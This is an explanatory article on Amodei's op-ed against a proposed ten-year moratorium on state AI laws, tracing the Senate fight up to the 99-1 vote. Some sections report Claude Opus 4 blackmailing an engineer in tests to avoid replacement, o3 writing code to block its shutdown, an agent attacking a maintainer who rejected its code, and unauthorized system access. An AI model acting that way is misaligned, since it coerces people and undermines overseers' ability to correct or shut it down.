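# Dario Amodei's June 2025 op-ed: the two-year AI forecast and the moratorium on state AI laws

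## The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and the case for it

On 5 June 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an op-ed in The New York Times opposing a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. One reason he gave was his forecast that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years". The plan was part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House had passed two weeks earlier and the Senate was then rewriting.

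The proposed moratorium relied on preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress had no general AI law to replace the state ones, and the law firm DLA Piper noted in *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) that preemption without a federal replacement is uncommon.

### Why it was in a budget bill

An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, where the Republicans held 53 seats. Industry groups had failed for years to find 60 votes for a national privacy law, according to MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on spending, taxes and debt, offered a way around the problem because it limits debate and needs only a simple majority.

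But the Byrd rule lets any senator challenge a provision in a reconciliation bill that has no real budgetary purpose. *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists six tests, two of which mattered here. A provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue and is not one of the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. It also fails if its budget effects are "merely incidental" to its policy aims. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on how the tests apply. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, which defeats the purpose of using reconciliation. The moratorium therefore had to be a condition of some spending, and its sponsors tied every version to $500 million.

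### The House text

The House version gave the money to the Commerce Department to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. The next subsection barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". States could still pass such laws.

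The definitions were broad (AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces them in full). An AI model was a software component that uses AI to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system was any tool, hardware or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making", including one based on ordinary statistical modeling with no AI. The Senate later kept that last definition. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that it might block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models (see her memo *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*).

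Under the proposed moratorium, states could still enforce laws that remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it, requirements that apply equally to AI and to other systems doing a comparable job, and reasonable, cost-based fees. A late change also exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty. A House committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the change followed talks with consumer protection groups and that one concern was child sexual abuse material.

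The first three exceptions were loosely drafted. They were joined by "and", so a strict reader could require a law to meet all three at once, which hardly any consumer law would do because hardly any has the promotion of AI as its main purpose. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer (2025), who both supported the moratorium, read the text more favorably. They treated the three as separate exceptions and thought that courts, if in doubt, might read the ban narrowly.

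The moratorium would have blocked Colorado's AI act, for example. From February 2026, the act was to require developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, a duty that applies only to AI. A state law making it a crime to spread AI-generated sexual deepfakes would have survived. Both examples come from Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. According to the same summary, though, people shown in such deepfakes could have lost the right to sue over them.

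The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Taxes and spending got most of the attention.

### The Senate's broadband condition

The House version looked unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told colleagues that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of modernizing federal computers. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replied in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025) that this "strains credulity". His objection seems right, since the Commerce Department can buy software whether or not Colorado enforces a discrimination law.

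Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, through which the federal government gives states $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The committee released its text on the evening of 5 June, the day Amodei's op-ed appeared, and an aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. Cruz's draft added $500 million to the program, let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and made compliance with the ten-year ban a condition of funding. The full text in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) shows that the draft also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

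In a revised draft of 25 June, the ban became a "temporary pause", still lasting ten years, and Cruz now presented it as a voluntary bargain. According to the committee's summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a state had to pause enforcement only if it chose to take a share of the new $500 million, and any other state could keep its laws and its existing broadband grant. Cantwell answered that the text held the full $42 billion "hostage".

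The quarrel turned on a distinction in federal grant law. The government had already "obligated" the original BEAD money, meaning that it had legally committed the funds to the states, but most of the cash had not gone out. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found two ways in which the new conditions could reach it:

- The draft let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, with no limit on which funds. A state that accepted a little of the new money and later slipped, even by accident, could lose its entire earlier award.
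- The department could also withdraw old money for unrelated reasons, such as poor performance. To get it back, the state would have to accept the moratorium, even if it had never asked for a cent of the $500 million.

Cantwell went further in her memo. States had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build the networks, and she read the draft as freezing those payments until a state certified that it was complying. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI.

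A spokesperson for Cruz replied in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) that the old money was already obligated and that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had confirmed that the condition covered only the new $500 million. This explains which money the condition covered at first, but it doesn't address the department's power to withdraw the old money, which would then no longer be obligated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, made Cruz's position harder to defend by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, correctly pointed out in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that an optional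 program could hardly do that.

Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, cleared the Senate version over the weekend of 21–22 June, a ruling that Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called a surprise. According to Axios (2025), it helped that parts of the section now had an official cost estimate showing a small effect on the budget. She then reopened the review, met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of 25 June, and asked for a rewrite, as Cantwell told reporters the next day in The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. On 27 June Senate Democrats announced that the provision could stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", as quoted in Axios's *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

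Republicans published a redraft the same day. The Center for American Progress judged that it fixed nearly every problem with the old BEAD money, but Arnold and Bullock argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) that the difficulties remained in the text of 30 June. They included a less noticed one in that list, which was that the wording would probably let an AI company itself sue to block a state law, and a right given to outsiders is not a condition of a grant.

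If the redraft did what the parliamentarian required, it left the moratorium legal but weak. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, $500 million comes to about $9 million each. California and New York, whose laws the supporters most wanted to stop, could easily turn that down.

### The supporters' case

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, had been arguing for a pause since May 2024, when he published an article on a "learning period moratorium". R Street put the idea to a House working group in April 2025. It argued that lawmakers helped the internet in the 1990s by mostly leaving it alone, and that they should do the same with AI at first, finding out which harms are real before writing rules for them.

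Supporters mainly complained about a "patchwork", their word for differing AI rules in up to 50 states. In testimony to the House hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer asked members to imagine someone in a dorm room or garage with an idea for an AI product who then faces hundreds of definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. Representative Laurel Lee of Florida also argued that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford lawyers for every state. Frazier and Thierer cited bills in New York and Illinois that would each require AI developers to file reports and undergo regular outside audits, on terms that differed between the states. They said a young company might manage one such regime but struggle with several. The argument is plausible, and it applies to any industry that sells across state lines, but the size of the burden is much less clear.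 Thierer's testimony contains no estimate of what compliance would cost a small firm, though a footnote cites someone else's analysis.

Supporters most often cited the figure of 1,000, which counts AI-related bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority in state legislatures and a few in Congress. Thierer himself said only that "many" of them took a top-down approach. The number of laws enacted was far smaller. Inside Global Tech reported dozens of state AI laws enacted in 2024 and 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, counted at least 200 laws that the ban would have blocked, but that figure covers automation in general, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving vehicles, as Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) explains. Each side chose the count that suited its case. A startup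 in June 2025 faced dozens of AI laws, or perhaps a couple of hundred by the widest definition, and could reasonably fear more.

A second argument was constitutional. Congress is responsible for keeping interstate commerce open, and AI services cross state lines by nature. According to Cruz's summary, no one state should be able to set AI policy for all the others. Companies that serve the whole country tend to follow the strictest large state, so California's legislature ends up writing rules for Texans who never voted for it. Thierer's September 2025 testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*, used this point against the familiar defense of states as laboratories of democracy, since every state has to take part in the experiment.

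This argument is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because if every firm follows California, each faces one demanding standard rather than 50 conflicting ones. Both problems can exist at once in different areas of law, but they call for different remedies, and a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws was a blunt remedy for either.

Supporters could cite two precedents, though neither is a close match. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce but left the rest of state internet law in place. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating air fares and routes but did not address aircraft safety. Some Democrats shared the concern about fragmentation. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI act with misgivings, endorsed a federal moratorium,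 and Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut publicly worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations".

Supporters also cited competition with China. Cruz's summary warned that America risked "ceding its dominance in the global AI race" unless Congress acted soon, and Lutnick called the bill "non-negotiable" for national security. Their evidence was mostly about Europe. Thierer blamed heavy regulation for the weakness of Europe's digital industry, and Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the House that even Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. Heather's point is a good argument for a single rulebook but a weaker one for a moratorium, because Europe has a rulebook and the bill did not contain one. Neither Cruz's summary nor Thierer's May testimony named an American AI project that a state law had held back.

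The last argument was that a pause would give Congress time to write one national AI law. Obernolte believed that states which had written their own rules would fight to keep them, and he blamed this for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before. He wanted Congress to act before the same thing happened with AI, and hoped it would not need the full ten years. Supporters said that laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products would still protect people in the meantime, since they apply to a company whether or not it uses AI, and that Congress could add more.

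David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also backed the moratorium, as did technology executives and venture capital firms. The National Small Business Association and the Chamber of Commerce supported it too, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). The small-business group's support is some evidence that the concern for small firms was more than a pretext for helping large ones. But Obernolte's plan depended on Congress using the pause to write a law, and no version of the moratorium's text gave Congress a deadline or any other reason to write one.

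## Amodei's case against the moratorium

Amodei objected that the moratorium would block state AI laws and put no national policy in their place. He called the supporters' motives "understandable" and accepted that inconsistent state laws might burden companies or weaken the country's position against China. But he thought the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly.

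### The op-ed

Amodei began with a story, retold in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, in which a man tells an AI system that a newer model will soon replace it. The system has access to his emails, which show that he is having an affair, and it threatens to forward the evidence to his wife unless he drops the plan. "This scenario isn't fiction," Amodei wrote. Anthropic's latest model had done something very similar a few weeks earlier.

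The model was Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's testing and results. Researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as having the same values, and it did so more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

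The researchers had given the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ways to avoid being replaced, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

Amodei added examples from two competitors. In a stress test, OpenAI's o3 model had written code to prevent its own shutdown, an example that CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025) also mentions. Google's Gemini was "approaching a point where it could help people carry out cyberattacks", a line that Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* quotes. The danger in the Google example is that people will misuse an obedient model, while in the other two it is that a model will work against people.

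Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" and could change the world fundamentally within two years, while over ten years "all bets are off". He therefore argued that without a federal plan, a moratorium would bring "the worst of both worlds", with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard in place of the moratorium. Developers of the most powerful models would have to adopt policies for testing them, publish those policies along with their plans for reducing risks, and disclose what they had done in response to the test results. Anthropic already published such material voluntarily. Amodei wanted the law to require its competitors to do the same, partly so that Congress could learn enough to "decide whether further government action is needed".

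Amodei thought states could legislate in the meantime if they kept their laws "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". He accepted that a federal standard would later preempt those laws, so his dispute with Cruz was largely about timing. He wanted Congress to write a national rule before overriding the states.

### A ten-year ban and a two-year forecast

The ten-year moratorium would have started when the bill became law in July 2025 and lasted until July 2035, eight years after the end of Amodei's two-year window in June 2027. Some supporters would have accepted a shorter moratorium. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, suggested that five years "might be the sweet spot". A five-year moratorium would have ended in July 2030, three years after the window closed.

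Amodei's argument against a ten-year moratorium would hold even if his forecast were badly wrong. If the change took three times as long as he expected and arrived in June 2031, the moratorium would still have four years left, whereas a five-year one would already have expired. The case against a five-year moratorium therefore depends much more on the forecast being roughly right.

Nor did Amodei have to be sure. He wrote "could", and a fair chance of rapid change is enough if being caught without rules would be costly. Say there is a 50% chance that AI changes dramatically during the moratorium, and a 40% chance that Congress then fails to respond in time. Together those make a 20% chance of the outcome he feared. The moratorium would be a bad bargain if that outcome cost more than five times what companies saved by not having to comply with state laws. (The numbers are only illustrative,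 since neither Amodei nor his opponents offered any.)

Amodei's case also depends on state laws being of some use when the change comes, which the op-ed addresses only briefly. Someone can expect AI to transform the world by 2027 and still doubt that state legislators will know what to do about it.

Congress could, however, override state laws later if they turned out badly. Rejecting the moratorium in 2025 left both levels of government free to act, though it meant some compliance costs in the meantime and, if Obernolte was right, stiffer resistance from states attached to their own rules. AEI called the loss of these options the strongest argument it had heard against the moratorium. It answered that keeping options open also has a drawback, because investors dislike not knowing what a legislature may do next, and that a moratorium gives up some flexibility in exchange for certainty.

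### Could Congress have ended it early?

As Frazier and Thierer pointed out, the moratorium left Congress free to pass an AI law at any time during the ten years. If AI had become alarming in 2027, Congress could have regulated it directly or let the states regulate it again.

That is legally correct, but lifting the moratorium would have taken a new act of Congress and normally 60 Senate votes, which the moratorium's own sponsors lacked. A minority could have kept it in place even after most senators had changed their minds. The supporters' favorite precedent isn't reassuring either, since Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a temporary measure in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016.

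The objection that Congress could easily end the moratorium also conflicts with the promise of certainty for companies. They could plan around the moratorium for ten years only if Congress was unlikely to end it.

AEI's cleverer reply was that the moratorium would make Congress act faster. It argued that state laws give federal politicians an excuse to avoid hard decisions, and that without them the pressure would fall entirely on Washington. That may be right, but the history of privacy law suggests otherwise. California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018. For years before that, states had left the field almost entirely to Congress, which did not pass a general privacy law then either.

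### Rapid change as a reason to wait

Anyone who expects AI to be unrecognizable in two years also has a reason to distrust rules written today. AEI noted that Colorado's lawmakers were already debating a major overhaul of their AI act and the European Union was considering delaying parts of its own. It concluded that governments might be rushing to regulate AI before anyone understands how to do it.

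Amodei later granted much of this. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. He saw a high risk that early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the most important dangers. He had learned this partly from Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, a company may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can revise such a list much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

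This was Amodei's reason for beginning with transparency. A law that requires a company to publish whatever safety tests it runs does not go out of date when the tests change. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published a month after the op-ed, opposed rigid government standards on the grounds that evaluation methods become outdated "within months".

Amodei's answer works for transparency laws but for little else. He did not explain in the op-ed why states should remain free to enforce a broad discrimination law such as Colorado's. A moratorium that exempted transparency laws would have addressed much of his argument, but no version before Congress included that exemption.

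### State bills that went beyond transparency

Amodei could ask states to keep their laws narrow, but he could not make them do so. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, criticized Amodei's case on this point. He wrote that the leading state proposals included "audit requirements, algorithmic assessments, consumer disclosures", and in some cases criminal penalties. He saw the real choice as one between a light federal transparency rule and intrusive state regimes.

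Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, doubted that even narrow state laws would work. He told Reason that 50 state transparency laws would be burdensome and could "actually make models less legible". He agreed with Amodei on the federal proposal, calling national transparency rules "absolutely the way to go".

Chilson described the bills accurately, but not every bill becomes law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting rules had not appeared. Most states were regulating particular uses of AI, and the few considering rules for AI developers mainly wanted transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state legislation through June 2026, similarly found that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones modeled on what companies already did became law.

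Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass, but the law requires third-party audits, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*. Audits go further than disclosure because an outsider checks the company's work, so Anthropic supported a state law that exceeded the limit Amodei had set. Daniel Didech, the bill's lead sponsor in the state House, nonetheless told NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this" because a federal law would be the best way to deal with catastrophic risks.

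### How much the blackmail test proves

Mittelsteadt also called the stress test "very contrived", and said that nobody needs an AI system's consent to switch it off.

Anthropic would agree with much of the first complaint. Its researchers invented the company and the affair in the story, and they deliberately closed off the model's milder options. The Anthropic system card describes such behavior as hard to elicit and concludes that the model's concerning behaviors did not amount to "a major new risk". The op-ed's opening story was much more alarming than Anthropic's own assessment.

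The point about the off switch is weaker. In the test, the model threatened the person who was going to use the switch and did nothing to the switch itself. A person under threat may decide to leave the model running.

A follow-up in June 2025 found the same behavior in other companies' models. Fortune (2025) reported that in a similar test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the lowest in the group. These high rates show how models act when cornered in one type of scenario, but they don't measure how often that will happen. Anthropic stressed in *Agentic Misalignment*, its account of this work, that everything had happened in simulations and that it knew of no real deployment in which a model had acted this way.

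A year later, the gap between tests and real use had narrowed. Anthropic (2026) reports that after a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an autonomous AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic called the case "a real-world warning sign". It also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. None of these incidents matches the blackmail scenario, and Mittelsteadt was right about the test as of June 2025. But the test has held up fairly well as an early warning, which is how Amodei used it.

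### The charge of regulatory capture

Within days of the op-ed, the magazine Reason accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that its rivals will find harder to follow. Reason argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way, and that the public should be suspicious whenever the head of an established firm asks for regulation.

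David Sacks made the same point far more bluntly in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, a transparency law that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and had proposed an early version of that exemption. He repeated that he preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that he had opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal alternative.

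The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about startups, because a law that begins at $500 million would not apply to a dorm-room founder. It answers the broader charge less completely, since a transparency law requires almost no extra work from Anthropic, which already published the documents, and some from any large competitor that did not. Companies in this industry can also outgrow an exemption quickly. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

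Even so, the advantage to Anthropic looks small. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had all adopted similar safety policies by then, so the new duty would have changed little for the companies best placed to compete with it. The moratorium would also have spared Anthropic from every state AI law for a decade, so a company interested only in avoiding costs had reason to support it. Amodei's motives also don't affect whether ten years was too long.

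### From publishing tests to blocking models

The op-ed only sketched the transparency standard, and Anthropic added detail on 7 July 2025, after the Senate vote. The rules would cover only the largest developers, with possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital projects. Each company would publish a plan for assessing and reducing serious risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear harms and models that act against their developers' intentions. It would certify that it was following the plan and publish a system card for each model it released. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which would also trigger existing whistleblower protections. The government would not set a minimum safety level for models.

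By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought this was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious dangers to cybersecurity. He now wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

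This was the next step in the plan Amodei had set out a year earlier, in which transparency would give lawmakers the evidence for stronger rules. It also illustrates his point about timing, because his own advice on how to regulate AI had changed after about twelve months, when the moratorium would still have had nine years left.

Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside the essay. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would report on their risks every six months, have an independent evaluator review those reports, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

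The framework is more tentative than the essay about the power to block models, and lists several options. A government agency might fine a company, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To guard against abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court first. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, would give its evaluator no power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) highlights this difference.

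Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted more accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its lead. In August, the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks again accused the company of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones. In the argument that followed, Sacks wrote that an AI regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that license drivers, and warned of long queues for approval while China moved ahead.

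Jeremy Kahn of Fortune sided with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026), noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Amodei's own comparison, to aviation, is less reassuring because two companies build most of the world's large airliners. The cost of designing an airliner probably explains that better than certification does, but training a frontier model is also enormously expensive. The charge of regulatory capture was weak when Anthropic wanted companies to publish documents, but it is stronger against a system in which a regulator can keep a product off the market.

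Anthropic's conditions for preemption had also become stricter. In the op-ed, a federal transparency standard was enough to displace state transparency laws. The Anthropic framework asks Congress not to preempt state law without first enacting a federal regime at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the framework would limit preemption to the specific tasks Congress has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and would preserve people's right to sue AI companies under state law.

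## The 99–1 vote and the later attempts to override state laws

In late June 2025 the White House and Republican leaders in both chambers supported the moratorium, but state officials of both parties were turning against it. On Friday 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to remove it from the bill. In their letter, quoted by News From The States, they praised the rest of the bill but warned that the moratorium threatened to "undo all the work states have done to protect our citizens". Forty state attorneys general also opposed it, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee counted 37 in *On AI, Congress Just Provided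 a Huge Win*. Inside Privacy reports that state legislators from all 50 states were opposed as well.

The parliamentarian had allowed the moratorium because it was tied to broadband money, but Axios judged that the link "backfired". Once advocacy groups warned that the whole $42 billion might be at risk, even a governor with no interest in AI had a reason to object. Republican objections mattered most because, as Axios pointed out on 30 June, four Republican votes would be enough to remove the provision if every Democrat also voted to remove it.

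### The compromise of 29 June

Blackburn was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic in the Senate. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent, and on 18 June she had joined Cantwell at an online event about the dangers of the moratorium. Cruz needed to win her over, and on 29 June the two announced a deal. It would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

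A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. At 9:55 that evening, Bullock and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), published a commentary saying that the amendment "seemingly fails to protect the laws its drafters intend to exempt". A coalition of more than 130 organizations argued that many of these laws "burden AI systems by design" because states had passed them in response to algorithms and AI. The Senate Commerce Committee reproduced the coalition's statement in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The ELVIS Act was an awkward example for Blackburn, since a rule aimed at AI voice cloning falls harder on AI than on anything else, and a company could call that burden disproportionate.

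Supporters read the clause differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the moratorium already spared generally applicable laws, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws, and that the compromise "simply" named a few more. That reading is reasonable for a broad child-safety law that happens to cover chatbots, but less so for laws written specifically about AI, including the one Blackburn most wanted to save. Courts would have had to decide which burdens were undue, and the coalition expected companies to challenge nearly any state law in the meantime.

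Advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, the right-wing podcaster, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press article published by Broadband Breakfast, reports that Davis had already appeared on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". It also reports that Davis said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Cruz, however, said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" when they spoke that night.

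Blackburn pulled out of the deal on Monday, little more than a day after announcing it. She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws on these subjects before passing its own. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

### What the Senate struck

Senators voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during a "vote-a-rama", a long session of back-to-back votes on amendments to a reconciliation bill. Cruz proposed the compromise on the floor and then withdrew it (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). Blackburn's amendment, published by the U.S. Senate, has one operative line: "Strike section 40012."

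Section 40012 was part of the Senate's substitute for the House text, so the Senate struck the ten-year "temporary pause" that applied to states taking a share of the new $500 million. It never voted on the House's outright ban or on the five-year compromise. The House dropped its ban two days later, when it accepted the Senate's bill by 218 votes to 214. Trump signed the bill on 4 July.

According to Axios (2025), Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have produced no count and no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Cruz then voted to strike his own provision. By then it was going to lose, and a senator who voted to keep it would have annoyed governors and children's groups without saving it.

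Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, mention that he opposed Trump's wider budget bill, but they give no reason for this vote. His vote does not establish that he was the only senator who supported the moratorium.

Senators were much more closely divided than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, an opponent who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, came close to agreeing. Steyer said that just hours before the vote "it looked like the moratorium might have survived". The vote shows that Cruz could not hold a majority for a ten-year ban with no accompanying federal law, but it is weak evidence of how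 many senators would have accepted a shorter ban or one that came with national rules.

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, said that a moratorium limited to state rules on extreme risks would probably have passed. Blackburn had, after all, accepted a deal that she believed protected children and artists, and withdrew when she learned that it might not protect them.

### Did Amodei make a difference?

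On 30 May, before the op-ed appeared, Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported for Semafor that Anthropic had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against the moratorium, which annoyed White House staff. Albergotti thought this "probably won't make much of a difference", because the plan faced high hurdles in Congress and the courts anyway. Albergotti was right about Congress, but only just. The moratorium had passed the House and satisfied the parliamentarian, and was a day from a Senate vote when Blackburn changed her mind.

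Three accounts written after the vote credit other people and groups with the result, and none mentions the op-ed or credits Anthropic. The Associated Press describes "a relentless campaign" by conservatives and quotes Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, calling Republican hostility to Big Tech "the differentiating factor". Axios lists governors, attorneys general, conservative pundits, faith groups, unions and more than 100 consumer and child advocacy groups. Transformer singles out LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, three groups active on AI safety, and doubts that Blackburn would have changed her mind without them.

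The arguments that changed votes also differed from Amodei's. Blackburn talked about children, musicians and conservatives. One of the people who wrote to Congress was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Hardly anyone in the final days discussed AI systems that resist being shut down.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia came closest to Amodei's argument about time. In a post on X on 3 June, two days before the op-ed came out, she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade, and that tying the states' hands was therefore "potentially dangerous", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Her change of mind mattered because the House had passed the bill by a single vote and had to vote again.

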